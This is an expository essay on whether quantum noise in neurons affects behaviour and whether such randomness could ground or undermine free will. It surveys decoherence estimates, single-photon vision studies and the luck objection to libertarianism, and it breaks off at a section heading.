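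The main objection is decoherence. When anything in the surroundings interacts with a superposed ion, it carries away information about where the ion is. After that, no measurement of the ion alone can reveal interference. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), Tegmark calculated how long this takes. A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have about a million sodium ions in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. The two positions are about 10 nanometres apart, so a single collision with a water molecule is enough to distinguish them. Each ion collides with a water molecule about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so with a million ions the first collision comes within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The events that matter for thought take at least a thousandth of a second. For microtubules, Tegmark estimated a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds.

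Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that a corrected calculation has microtubules staying coherent for 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and for up to a tenth of a second if the surrounding water and gel are suitably ordered. *Quantum Models of Mind* recalculated the time and got 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, depending on which interaction destroys the coherence. As *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) points out, the estimates for this proposal span twelve orders of magnitude because they depend on disputed assumptions about conditions inside the cell.

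Recent work has not settled the matter. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) confirms Tegmark's result for neurons, but finds that his figure is not an upper limit for microtubules if their surroundings respond much more slowly than ordinary water. It does not claim that useful coherence exists there. In the model of *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026), structural irregularities break up long-range coherence. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a different carrier, phosphorus nuclei, which interact very weakly with their surroundings. He estimates that they could stay coherent for a second in solution and for about a day inside a certain cluster of calcium and phosphate.

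Even a long coherence time would not be enough for the brain to work as a quantum computer. Wiseman and Eisert point out that a quantum computer can correct its own errors only if its basic operations already fail less than about once in a thousand times, which they consider unrealistic in a warm, wet brain. They also doubt that evolution would have favoured such a computer, because animals do not need to solve the problems at which quantum computers excel, such as factoring large numbers.

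Decoherence is a strong objection to these theories, but it does not make the brain deterministic. Tegmark calls the brain classical because its neurons are never noticeably in two states at once. Suppose an ion is equally likely to turn up inside or outside a cell. Decoherence explains why the two possibilities stop interfering, but not why the ion turns up inside rather than outside. Albrecht and Phillips's argument depends only on a supply of uncertain outcomes, which collisions keep providing even if coherence does not last.

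### Seeing a single photon

The eye offers a more direct test of whether a single quantum event can change what someone does. Rods are the eye's receptor cells for dim light. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines whether a rod will absorb a photon that reaches it. So if a person can see one photon, an undetermined event can settle whether they report a flash.

In 1942, Selig Hecht and two colleagues tested themselves with flashes that delivered an average of 50 to 400 photons to the eye. Most of these photons never reach a rod, and the researchers estimated that they saw a flash when their rods absorbed five to seven. Those photons were spread over about 500 rods, so a rod must be able to respond to a single photon. But the number of photons in an ordinary flash varies at random, so no experiment of this kind could show what happens when exactly one arrives.

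In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues used a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into a pair. When a camera detected one photon of the pair, the researchers knew the other was on its way to the eye. Three men sat in the dark and heard two sounds 0.8 seconds apart, each marking a moment when a photon might arrive. They said which sound the photon came with and rated their confidence.

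In the 2,420 trials with a single photon, the men were right 51.6% of the time. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina, so even someone who noticed every signal and otherwise guessed would be right only 53% of the time. But the 51.6% result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The men were also right 50.5% of the time in control trials where the camera had detected no photon, and the difference between the two figures is about as large as its margin of error. The best evidence comes from the roughly 250 answers they gave with high confidence, of which 60% were correct. Guessing would produce a result that good only about once in a thousand experiments.

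Holmes, Victora and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light*, think it likely that people can see single photons, but want a much larger study with as many control trials as real ones. Evidence from the retina suggests that they cannot. According to the review *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, a stage in one of the eye's two main pathways eliminates almost all responses to single photons. Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, compared people's vision with the output of primate retinas under closely matching conditions. They found that people depend on this pathway to see the faintest lights, and concluded that it prevents them from seeing single photons.

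One photon can determine whether a person sees a flash, even if seeing it takes several. Suppose that someone sees a flash whenever their rods absorb at least six photons, and that flashes produce six absorptions on average. By the Poisson formula, the person will see 55% of the flashes. For 16% of the flashes, the rods absorb exactly six photons, and one fewer would have changed the person's answer from "yes" to "no".

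Anyone can deliberately connect their behaviour to quantum events, for example by deciding to raise a hand when a Geiger counter next clicks. The experiments on vision suggest that the nervous system is sensitive enough to make such a connection by itself, at least at the senses. They do not show that collisions inside the brain regularly change what people do.

### What quantum randomness leaves open

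Even if quantum uncertainty affects behaviour, there may still be only one possible future. Quantum mechanics describes a system by a wave function, which gives the probability of each possible result of a measurement. The Schrödinger equation, which governs how the wave function changes over time, is deterministic. It typically leads to a superposition of several results, and physicists disagree about why observers only ever see one.

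Collapse theories modify the Schrödinger equation so that the wave function sometimes jumps at random to one of the possibilities. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed in 1986 that each particle does this on its own about once in several hundred million years. A single particle would almost never collapse during an experiment, but a gram of matter contains so many particles that tens of millions of collapses would occur every second. If a theory like this is true, the laws of nature are indeterministic. Tegmark wrote in 1999 that no experiment had shown a need to modify the equation. Holmes and colleagues have proposed a test that uses human vision. They would send an observer a photon in a superposition of going to the left and right sides of the retina, and compare the observer's answers with those for photons sent to one side at random. Standard quantum mechanics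 predicts no difference.

Bohmian mechanics is deterministic. In this theory, a wave function that never collapses guides particles that always have definite positions. The theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics.

The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, is also deterministic, but has no hidden positions. The Schrödinger equation always holds, and every possible result occurs in its own branch of the universe. If an ion can go left or right, one future version of the observer sees it on the left and another sees it on the right. If God replayed history, the same branches would appear. Even Laplace's intelligence could not tell the observer which result they will see, because each result will be seen by a future version of them.

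People often cite Bell's theorem as proof that quantum events are undetermined. John Bell showed in 1964 that a large class of hidden-variable theories must disagree with quantum mechanics. A simple version of his argument uses pairs of photons that fly apart towards two polarising filters, each set at random to 0°, 60° or 120°. When both filters have the same angle, either both photons pass or neither does. A natural explanation is that the two photons leave their source with the same instructions, such as "pass at 0°, pass at 60°, stop at 120°".

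Any such list has three entries but only two possible instructions, so at least two entries must match. At least one of the three possible pairs of different angles therefore gives matching results. If the photons carried instructions, they would behave alike at least a third of the time when the filters had different angles. Quantum mechanics predicts that they do so only a quarter of the time, and experiments on entangled particles have repeatedly confirmed its predictions.

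The argument assumes that neither filter can affect the photon at the other end. In Bohm's theory a filter can do this, because the wave function connects distant particles. The argument also assumes that each measurement has a single result, which is not the case in many-worlds. Finally, it assumes that the choice of angles is independent of the photons' instructions. A few physicists, including Gerard 't Hooft, have explored theories without this independence. In such theories, whatever sets the filters, whether a machine or a person's brain, must always be correlated with the photons in just the right way. Most physicists find this too contrived to believe. Bell's theorem therefore does not exclude determinism, because it excludes hidden variables only if they are local, meaning that distant measurements cannot affect them, and only if the settings are independent.

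Recordings of neurons cannot show which of these interpretations is correct, because the interpretations make practically the same predictions about neurons. There is also no known reason why the brain would work differently if its noise were deterministic. In *Randomness, Quantum Uncertainty, and Emergence*, Schilling proposes investigating this by comparing two otherwise identical artificial neural networks, one that gets its random numbers from a deterministic program and one that gets them from a quantum device. Schilling hopes to detect an unknown principle of order, but sees no reason in known physics to expect a difference between the networks.

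### The argument from missing digits

Potter and colleagues nevertheless argue that determinism is false at every scale, including the scale of brains. They say that determinism requires the world to be in a completely definite state, which the uncertainty principle rules out. They also say that Bell's theorem seems to exclude hidden variables, and that the many-worlds interpretation fails to explain why only one of the possible results occurs in the universe we experience.

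These arguments count against determinism only on some interpretations. If Bohm was right, particles have definite positions, and the uncertainty principle limits what observers can know about them. If many-worlds is right, the complete state of the world is a wave function, which is definite even though it assigns no exact position and momentum to a particle. Bell's theorem does not refute either interpretation. A supporter of many-worlds would also reply that it does explain why people experience one result, because each branch contains a version of the observer who sees only that branch's result. A separate and harder problem is to explain what a probability of 35% means if every possible result happens.

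Some physicists point out that the Schrödinger equation never creates or destroys information. Potter and colleagues reply that this is true only until something actually happens and the wave function collapses. Their reply faces the same difficulty, because interpretations of quantum mechanics disagree about whether the wave function ever collapses.

They also argue that the early universe could not have fixed everything that happened later, such as the invention of the iPhone, because a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information and the expansion of the universe keeps creating new possibilities. But a deterministic world does not need to contain a description of its future. For example, the pattern in Wolfram's row of cells begins with a single black cell and spreads to more cells over time, but a rule that fits in two sentences determines the colour of every cell at every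 step.

Potter and colleagues are more convincing when they criticise what they call "Las Vegas arguments", arguments that what happens in the quantum realm stays there. One is that classical physics has proved that large objects behave deterministically. In reply, Potter and colleagues cite the historian Marij van Strien, who found that physicists before quantum mechanics increasingly treated determinism as an assumption they needed in order to do science, not as something they had established. Another is that decoherence removes quantum randomness, but it removes only interference. A third is that the randomness averages out. It does for a planet's orbit over a few centuries, but this does not show that it does for a brain.

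Their own argument about large objects relies on work by the physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin. Classical physics describes the position of an object by a real number, which usually has infinitely many digits with no pattern. Such a number contains infinite information. Del Santo and Gisin argue that if a finite region can't hold infinite information, then physical quantities don't have all these digits. Beyond some point, there is no fact about what the next digit is.

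The doubling map produces a record of lefts and rights that gives the binary digits of its starting number. Suppose that this number is 0.0110100101 and has no further digits, not even zeros. The first ten entries in the record are then fixed, but nothing in the starting state fixes the eleventh. The future of any chaotic system eventually depends on such later digits of its starting state. If Del Santo and Gisin are right that the present state does not fix all of these digits, chaos would leave the future open even without quantum mechanics.

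However, a limit on how much information a region can store may be only a limit on how much anyone can retrieve from it. In standard quantum mechanics, the two numbers that describe the simplest quantum object can have infinitely many digits, even though measuring the object gives a single 0 or 1. The limit on what a measurement gives therefore does not show that the digits don't exist.

Missing digits alone would also not make the future open. A computer stores every number with a limited number of digits, but a simulation of a chaotic system gives the same result each time because the program rounds by a fixed rule. Potter and colleagues accept this about simulations. For the future to be open, the missing digits in the real world must be filled in by chance. This is a further assumption about the laws of nature, and no measurement could test it directly, since no instrument reads infinitely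 many digits. Del Santo and Gisin present their view as an alternative interpretation of classical physics.

Potter and colleagues mention a simulation of three black holes whose later paths depended on differences in starting position smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. They call this length the smallest possible division of space, and conclude that the starting positions could never be definite enough to fix the outcome. But physicists have not established that space has a smallest division.

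### Single events and pervasive indefiniteness

Potter and colleagues reject the way many philosophers imagine an undetermined choice, as a mostly deterministic process that a quantum event occasionally interrupts. Derk Pereboom describes such events as "percolating up" to the level of neurons, much as a Geiger counter turns the decay of one atom into the movement of a needle. Potter and colleagues accept that single quantum events sometimes have large effects, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in a computer's memory or damages DNA in a way that leads to cancer. But they see little evidence that one quantum event can usually change whether a neuron fires, and none that decisions in mammals are generally sensitive to one spike in one cell.

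They think instead that everything in the brain is slightly indefinite all the time. A large molecule in a cell has about 10¹⁴ collisions every second, and the earlier state does not fully determine the outcome of any of them. On this view, the future becomes less definite the further ahead one looks, rather than splitting into distinct alternatives.

This view is hard to reconcile with their doubts about single events. It requires the brain to be chaotic, so that tiny indefinite details eventually make a large difference. But in a chaotic system, moving one ion also eventually makes a large difference. If the brain suppresses the effect of moving a single ion, it should also suppress the effect of a missing hundredth digit. The two views are easier to reconcile if the doubts are about which event to credit with the outcome. When 10¹⁴ collisions happen at once and any of them could have changed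 the outcome, it makes little sense to say that one of them settled the decision.

If the brain is chaotic, quantum uncertainty could quickly grow large enough to affect spikes. Wiseman and Eisert cite a calculation that quantum uncertainty would make the orientation of Hyperion, a moon of Saturn, completely unpredictable within 20 years. They expect a brain to take far less time because it is much smaller and more complicated. If differences grow e-fold every 20 milliseconds, the formula for the prediction horizon implies that one starting at 10⁻²⁰ of its final size reaches that size in roughly 0.9 seconds. But the 20-millisecond growth time is only illustrative, and nobody knows whether such tiny differences in a real brain grow as fast as larger ones.

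### Are brains close enough to deterministic?

Other philosophers think quantum randomness makes no practical difference to the brain. Pereboom describes a view on which there is so much redundancy that "at the neural level, indeterminacy all but vanishes". Ted Honderich held that neural events are determined even though events among small particles are not. Daniel Dennett compared the mind to a robot designed to resist microscopic noise.

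A digital computer can behave almost deterministically even if the physical events underlying it are undetermined. Its transistors are subject to quantum mechanics, but at every step the circuits restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1, so small disturbances do not build up. A neuron's spikes also restore signals, because they are all-or-nothing, but a synapse in the cortex can then fail to pass the spike on. If a synapse releases a vesicle for only 10% of the spikes that reach it, and the molecular collisions behind this are undetermined, its behaviour is far from deterministic.

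Near-determinism is more plausible for decisions than for synapses. In the model of accumulating evidence, noise overturned a strongly favoured choice only about one time in 55, and a person choosing between tea and vinegar is presumably far more consistent. Someone could therefore accept that most spikes are undetermined and still think that most choices are very nearly determined, though not choices between almost equally attractive options.

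Small departures from determinism can also add up. If noise overturns only one choice in a thousand, and a person makes 50 choices a day, there is about a 50% chance that noise will overturn none of their choices in two weeks. Most of these choices will not matter, but some will have lasting effects. Donald gives the example of a driver who narrowly avoids a collision because they left home a second earlier or later.

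## Why is randomness said not to give anyone free will?

Suppose that undetermined events in people's brains do settle some of their choices, at least when the options are almost equally attractive. Two people, Ruth and Tom, each find a wallet full of cash and are torn between returning it and keeping it. Ruth puts a Geiger counter near a weak radioactive source, where it has a 50% chance of clicking within the next second. She will return the wallet if it clicks in that time and keep it if it doesn't. Tom thinks the matter over and makes up his mind, but because of undetermined noise in his neurons, there is still a 50% chance just before he decides that he will return the wallet rather than keep it.

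Ruth has no control over whether the counter clicks. She chose to use it and could ignore the result, so she may still be to blame if she keeps the wallet. But if Tom's neurons work with the same odds, it is hard to explain why he has more control over his choice than Ruth has over the click.

### The dilemma

This worry is one half of an old argument that free will is impossible:

1. Every choice is either determined or partly random.
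2. If a choice is determined, it was fixed before the person made it, so it was not free.
3. If a choice is partly random, it was not under the person's control, so it was not free.
4. Therefore, no choice is free.

Compatibilists reject the second premise, while libertarians accept it and reject the third. Anyone who accepts all three has to be a sceptic about free will.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "random" means. If it means "not determined", the first premise is trivially true and the third needs an argument. If it means "outside anyone's control", the third premise is trivially true, but libertarians will deny the first. Widerker and Schnall (2015) defend libertarianism this way in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, arguing that an undetermined event can be either a random occurrence or a free action.

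The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that causes necessitate their effects. He concluded that removing necessity from human action also removes its causes, and that the liberty that remains is "the very same thing with chance".

Hobart (1934), a pseudonym of Dickinson Miller, based a similar argument on praise and blame in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*. When people reproach themselves with "How selfish!", they attribute what they did to a fault in their character. If the act did not come from their character, the reproach makes no sense. Hobart compared an undetermined act of will to a person's legs suddenly springing up and carrying them somewhere they did not prefer to go. He did not claim that determinism is true, and he allowed that people's actions might include slight undetermined swerves, but he thought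 any such swerve would be a "sheer loss" of freedom.

In *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (1961), the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued that libertarians have no third possibility besides determinism and pure chance. He defined determinism as the view that a superhuman calculator could predict every event from an earlier state of the world, and pure chance as the view that even this calculator could not predict some events. Each view is the denial of the other, so one of them must be true. This supports the first premise if "random" means "not determined", but it does not show that people lack control over the events the calculator can't predict.

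Hume's version fails if a cause does not have to guarantee its effect. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a bomb wired to a Geiger counter. If the bomb goes off, the radioactive material near the counter caused the explosion, although nothing guaranteed that it would. Runyan's *Including or Excluding Free Will* describes a machine that keeps stamping "Coca Cola" on pieces of tin until a radioactive decay stops it. The machine causes every movement of the stamp, but it is never certain that the stamp will keep moving.

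In the same way, Tom's honesty could cause him to return the wallet even though it might not have done so. Hobart's comparison with the legs therefore does not fit Tom's case. Tom wants both to be honest and to have the money, so either way he will act on one of his own wishes. But this reply shows only that his choice has a cause in his character, not that he controls which wish he acts on.

### Three claims about randomness

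When philosophers say that randomness cannot give anyone free will, they may mean that it is not sufficient for free will, that it is not necessary, or that it reduces people's control over what they do.

Randomness is not sufficient for free will, and a single counterexample is enough to show this. Moore points out in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* that undetermined events occur in stars and decaying atoms, which have no free will. Neurons in a dish also release neurotransmitter at random. If an undetermined event in a sleeping woman's brain makes her arm twitch, she has not moved it freely. Libertarians accept that randomness is not sufficient, and typically say that the person, or the person's reasons, must also bring the action about.

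Compatibilists believe that free will does not require randomness. Defending this claim requires an account of free will that a person could satisfy even if only one future were possible, and no discovery about neural noise could supply one.

The claim that randomness reduces control is much stronger than the claim that randomness is not sufficient for control. Oxygen is not sufficient for a fire, but it doesn't follow that oxygen puts fires out. Widerker and Schnall think indeterminism leaves room for free action but does not make an action free. To refute them, a critic would have to show that people have less control over an undetermined choice than they would if it were determined.

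Noise in the brain sometimes clearly reduces a person's control. Someone who prefers tea to vinegar, for example, has less control if noise occasionally makes them reach for the vinegar. But if someone is evenly torn between two options, neither outcome goes against a settled preference, so an argument that they lack control has to rely on something else.

### Rerunning Alice's choice

Van Inwagen, who had used the replay of history to explain determinism, used it to pose a problem for libertarians in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth. Suppose that her choice was undetermined, and that God repeatedly returns the world to exactly its state just before she chose. She will sometimes tell the truth and sometimes lie. In van Inwagen's example, which the teaching page *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes, she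 tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. A fair coin would typically give a result like this, since the number of heads in 1,001 tosses usually varies by about 16 either way.

Van Inwagen thinks anyone who watched these replays would become convinced that the result of the next one was a matter of chance. Nothing distinguishes the next replay from the original choice, so that choice was a matter of chance too. And if it was mere chance whether Alice lied or told the truth, it is hard to see how she was able to determine which she did.

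Shabo explains in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that van Inwagen is convinced that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism. Van Inwagen therefore believes that something must be wrong with the argument that randomness cannot give anyone free will, but he cannot find the mistake.

Shabo reports an objection by the philosopher Laura Ekstrom, who thinks the argument uses "chance" in two senses. An event can be a matter of chance because its probability beforehand was less than 1, or because it happened without any intention or purpose. Only the second sense obviously excludes free will, and Alice's choice is a matter of chance only in the first sense, because she intended to tell the truth and had reasons for doing so.

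Widerker and Schnall question whether the frequency with which Alice tells the truth would settle at any particular value over the replays. In their view, what happens in each replay depends on Alice, and for all we know she would tell the truth every time. An undetermined event need not have a definite probability, as Aaronson's discussion of freebits showed. But this reply doesn't help anyone who thinks free will comes from quantum noise in neurons, because quantum mechanics gives definite probabilities to quantum events.

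Van Inwagen supports the argument with a second example. A politician asks a friend to promise not to reveal a damaging secret. The friend somehow knows there is a 57% chance he will keep quiet and a 43% chance he will tell the press, so it would be wrong for him to promise silence. Because people who believe they are able to do something are normally in a position to promise it, van Inwagen infers that the friend is not able to keep silent.

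One reply, which Widerker and Schnall credit to Michael Bratman, is that making the promise might ensure that the friend keeps quiet. Van Inwagen therefore changed the example so that the outcome remains undetermined even after the promise. Widerker and Schnall answer that everyone who makes a promise does so knowing they could still break it, perhaps on a whim.

The size of the probability also matters more than its source. Someone who forgets 43% of their appointments should not promise to meet a friend at the airport, even if their forgetfulness is determined. Someone who has an undetermined one-in-a-million chance of not turning up can promise with a clear conscience. The example shows that people should not make promises they are likely to break, but it does not show that they are unable to do what is undetermined.

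### A Geiger counter inside the head

Shabo tries to rebuild van Inwagen's argument without the words "chance" and "luck". In the example, Clara can accept a bet by turning a key on a machine, which then uses a quantum event to light up red or white with equal probability. She doubles her money if the light is red and loses it if the light is white. Clara doesn't know that scientists put an implant in her head a month earlier. When the implant works, it scrambles the signals in her brain as she deliberates and makes her equally likely to turn the key or leave it alone. The implant fails half the time, and then her own deliberation happens to produce the same odds.

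There are therefore four possible outcomes, each with a probability of 25%. Shabo compares them as follows:

1. Which light comes on is not up to Clara.
2. When the implant works, her choice is no more up to her than the light is.
3. When the implant fails, her choice is no more up to her than when it works.
4. Therefore, her own undetermined choice is not up to her.

Libertarians will probably reject the third step because Clara bases her choice on her reasons when the implant fails, but not when it works, or at least not in the same way. Shabo replies that Clara can act on one of two sets of reasons without it being up to her which set prevails, and challenges libertarians to say what she can do when the implant fails that she cannot do when it works. This does not prove that free will is impossible, nor does Shabo claim that it does.

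They cannot just appeal to how it feels to choose. Widerker and Schnall say that people experience a decision as something they do, unlike a thought that pops into their heads. They also say that someone who watched Alice's replays would see her making a choice each time. But when the implant works, Clara's choice makes just as much sense to her, and just beforehand her brain is in a state equivalent to one her own deliberation could have produced. She would presumably feel just as much in control.

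Moore gives a different argument for the same conclusion. Nobody controls whether an atom decays in a remote part of space. The same laws apply to particles in the brain, so Tom doesn't control whether a calcium channel opens in one of his synapses. If people also don't control the effects of causes they don't control, and events like this settle what Tom does, then he doesn't control what he does.

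If this argument worked, people with deterministic brains would have no control over their arms, because they do not control single channels either. Compatibilists would reject that conclusion. A driver can control a car without controlling the molecules in its engine, as long as the molecules together make the car do what the driver wants.

Tom does have some control that Ruth lacks. If he had found a photograph of the owner's children in the wallet, he might have become more likely to return it. Nothing Ruth learned about the owner would change the counter's chance of clicking unless she moved the radioactive source. Tom also returns the wallet because he wants to be honest, while Ruth returns it because the counter clicked.

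So Tom's reasons influence how likely he is to return the wallet. But once they have brought the probability to 50%, nothing else about him before the choice makes it go one way rather than the other, and in that respect he is no better off than Ruth. His reasons would have influenced his choice at least as much if they had determined it. Libertarians therefore have to explain what kind of control the indeterminism adds.

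### Luck and explanation

The American philosopher Alfred Mele presents the problem as one of luck. Widerker and Schnall describe Mele's story of a goddess, Diana, who wants to create people with free will. She is a libertarian, so she makes sure that after someone has judged which option is best, they can still decide against it. One of her creatures, Joe, judges that it would be best to do something and decides to do it. In another possible world with the same laws and past, Joe makes the same judgement but decides otherwise.

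Mele argues that nothing before the decision can explain the difference between the two worlds, because everything up to then was the same. The difference is therefore just luck. Since people do not control what is just luck, Joe does not decide freely in the other world, so he was never free to do otherwise. In *Have Compatibilists Solved the Luck Problem for Libertarians?*, Kearns and Mele (2014) argue that attempts by two compatibilists, John Fischer and Manuel Vargas, to solve this problem for libertarians are inadequate.

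In a later version, Mele avoids the word "luck". Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football match, and a gambler offers him a bribe to toss it late. Bob tries as hard as he can to resist, but at noon he decides to cheat, and tosses the coin at 12:02. Since Bob did everything he could to make the right decision more likely, it is hard to see how he had enough control to deserve blame for the wrong one.

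Widerker and Schnall object that this makes it sound as if Bob finished his efforts and then waited to see what he would decide. On their view, the decision at noon was something he did, either because he had changed his mind or because he gave in to temptation. Their description is fairer to libertarians, but they assume that Bob controlled whether he gave in without explaining how, which is what Mele asks libertarians to do.

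Neil Levy, another critic, argues that responsibility requires a contrastive explanation, which explains why someone did one thing rather than another. On his view, if a thief is responsible for stealing a necklace rather than leaving it alone, there must be an explanation of why the thief stole it rather than leaving it. Widerker and Schnall reply that Levy confuses why the thief is responsible with why the thief stole. They say the thief is responsible for stealing rather than not stealing because the thief knew it was wrong and could have refrained, and that this doesn't require an explanation of why the thief did not refrain.

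We can often explain why something happened without explaining why it happened rather than something else. Doctors can explain a patient's lung cancer by years of heavy smoking, even if they cannot explain why this patient developed it and another equally heavy smoker did not. Similarly, Tom's honesty can explain why he returned the wallet, even though he might have kept it with the same character and thoughts. His undetermined choice is therefore not irrational or inexplicable.

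However, explaining an event does not show that anyone controlled it. The radioactive source explains why Ruth's counter clicked, but she had no control over the click. Neither our ability to explain Tom's choice nor the lack of a contrastive explanation for it proves whether he controlled it.

### Chance in the course of deliberation

In the replay argument, the outcome seems to depend on one undetermined moment when Alice chooses. *Indeterminist Free Will* (McCall and Lowe, 2005) argues that this puts the indeterminism in the wrong place. Its example is Jane, deciding between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Colorado. She prefers surfing to rafting and is about to choose Hawaii when she notices a photograph of the Grand Canyon. She looks up riding tours, finds that a beach house would be cheaper, and finally chooses Hawaii.

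McCall and Lowe say that both options remain possible throughout this process, and that Jane judges how much weight to give each reason. If God replayed her deliberation 1,000 times, she might choose Hawaii 452 times and Colorado 548 times. But every choice would follow from a series of reasonable steps, and McCall and Lowe hold that something that happens for a reason doesn't happen by chance.

They accept that adding separate random events to Alice's deliberation, such as one that made her think of a good reason to lie, would not help. They contrast such events with a continuous process. When a coin lands, the probability of heads jumps from a half to one or zero, but during a deliberation the probability of each option changes smoothly.

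However, chance can still determine a decision whose probability changes smoothly. Suppose Ruth adds a point for every second in which her counter clicks and subtracts a point for every second without a click. She will return the wallet if the total reaches 10 and keep it if the total reaches −10. Reaching a limit takes 100 seconds on average, and the probability that she will return the wallet changes by only five percentage points at a time. If she sets the limits at 1,000 and −1,000, it changes by 0.05 percentage points at a time, but the clicks still determine what she does.

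McCall and Lowe's appeal to reasons is more convincing, because it identifies something that Jane's deliberation has and the counter lacks. Levy objected that it only moves the problem from Jane's choice to how she weighs her reasons. If she gives surfing more weight in one replay than in another that began in the same state, the reasons she had at the start cannot explain why. McCall and Lowe reply in *The Determinists Have Run Out of Luck* (2008) that Levy treats a reason as decisive only if it makes every other choice impossible, whereas for a libertarian the decisive reason is just the one the person acted on.

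McCall and Lowe illustrate this with a surprising 2005 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, which supported a doctor's challenge to Quebec's ban on private health insurance. They think it would be absurd to say that the judges, who weighed the arguments with great care, decided by luck.

The case shows that people do not call a carefully reasoned decision lucky just because it surprised them. But the judges' reasoning may have been fully determined, so the case is weak evidence about undetermined decisions. If lawyers learned that the same judges, in exactly the same state, would have ruled the other way in half of all replays, the losing side could reasonably feel unlucky.

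### The disappearing agent

Pereboom's objection applies to theories that say a free choice is caused only by earlier events, such as the person's having certain wishes and reasons, and that these events leave the outcome open. It does not depend on luck or on comparing possible worlds. Tom's honesty favours returning the wallet, his wish for money favours keeping it, and the two are equally strong. The events that could cause his choice only make each outcome 50% likely, so nothing, including Tom, settles which one happens. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent, because the person seems to play no part at the point where one possibility becomes actual.

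Mark Balaguer, who responds to criticisms by Pereboom and others in *Replies to McKenna, Pereboom, and Kane* (2012), has a narrower idea of the randomness that threatens free will. Moore quotes Balaguer as saying that a decision is random in the relevant sense if it "just happened to me". A libertarian can say that Tom's decision did not just happen to him, because making a decision is something a person does. On this view, Tom settles the matter by deciding, and anyone who looks for something earlier that settled it is asking for determinism.

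This is a fair reply to the demand for an earlier cause. But Clara also makes a decision, or something very much like one, when the implant is working. To answer Pereboom fully, a libertarian would need to explain why Tom's decision counts as settling the matter if hers does not.

Some libertarians say that a person can cause a choice directly, in a way that isn't reducible to events in the person's brain. On this view, Tom causes his own choice, but the replay argument still applies. If God replayed Tom's choice, Tom might directly cause himself to return the wallet in half the replays and keep it in the other half, with no prior difference to explain why.

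### Nobody chooses their own character

Even if Tom's reasons had determined his choice, he might not be responsible for having those reasons. The British philosopher Galen Strawson argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), calls this the Basic Argument and says that it works whether determinism is true or false. Klemick, in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, discusses a well-known version, which runs roughly as follows:

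1. In any situation, people do what they do because of the way they are.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must therefore be ultimately responsible for the way they are.
3. To be responsible for that, they would have had to choose it, guided by preferences they already had.
4. They would then have to be responsible for those earlier preferences, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

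Suppose that Tom is fairly honest because of his genes and how his parents raised him, neither of which he chose. Now suppose that chance molecular events also affected how his brain grew, as they may in fruit flies that prefer to turn left. He did not choose those events either. Undetermined events can make Tom's character depend less on the distant past, but they do not make him the source of that character.

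Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, disputes the second step, arguing that common-sense ideas about responsibility partly support and partly contradict the requirement that people create themselves. For example, people admire a friend's generosity without asking whether the friend chose to be generous. Compatibilists can also accept that nobody is responsible in Strawson's ultimate sense, but say that praise, blame and promises depend on something less demanding.

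Strawson's argument is a strong reason to doubt that randomness could make people the ultimate source of what they do, but it gives no reason to think that randomness reduces control, because its conclusion is the same for people whose brains have no noise.

### Do compatibilists have the same problem?

Philosophers usually treat luck as a problem for libertarians, since only they say that free will requires indeterminism. McKenna (2025) argues that compatibilists face it too. Levy reached a similar conclusion earlier in *The luck problem for compatibilists*, but considers the problem less serious for compatibilists when taken by itself.

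Many compatibilists think that people could have free will whether or not determinism is true. They therefore also need to explain how an undetermined choice like Tom's can be under his control. A common compatibilist account is that people act freely if they are responsive to reasons, meaning that they would recognise and act on good reasons to do something else. McKenna argues that this is not enough to solve the problem, and Tom's case shows why it might not be. Tom is responsive to reasons, since learning more about the owner would change the odds, but this does not explain how he controls which outcome occurs given his current odds. McKenna proposes another solution, but the abstract of a talk on the subject, *Facing the Luck Problem for Compatibilists*, describes some of its results as "not altogether satisfying".

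Compatibilists could instead agree with Hobart that only determined choices are free, but determinism alone would not give Tom the control that Hobart had in mind. Suppose Ruth replaces her Geiger counter with a pseudo-random number generator whose seed she does not know. The result is now determined, but she has no more control over it than before. Similarly, if Bohmian mechanics is true, the exact positions of particles in Tom's brain and surroundings determine whether he returns the wallet. His honesty and his wish for money are still equally strong, and which one he acts on still depends on tiny differences in those positions, which he neither knows nor cares about. Hobart wanted people's characters to determine what they do, but Tom's character would not determine what he does, even though only one future was possible.

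## Can noise have a part in free will without being its source?

In Tom's case, noise enters when his reasons have left a 50% chance that he will return the wallet and nothing else about him settles the matter. This timing is especially bad for a libertarian account of free will, so several philosophers and scientists give noise a different role. For example, it might affect which options Tom thinks of, or be an obstacle he has to overcome. On these theories, his control comes from something other than the noise.

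### Chance suggests, the person selects

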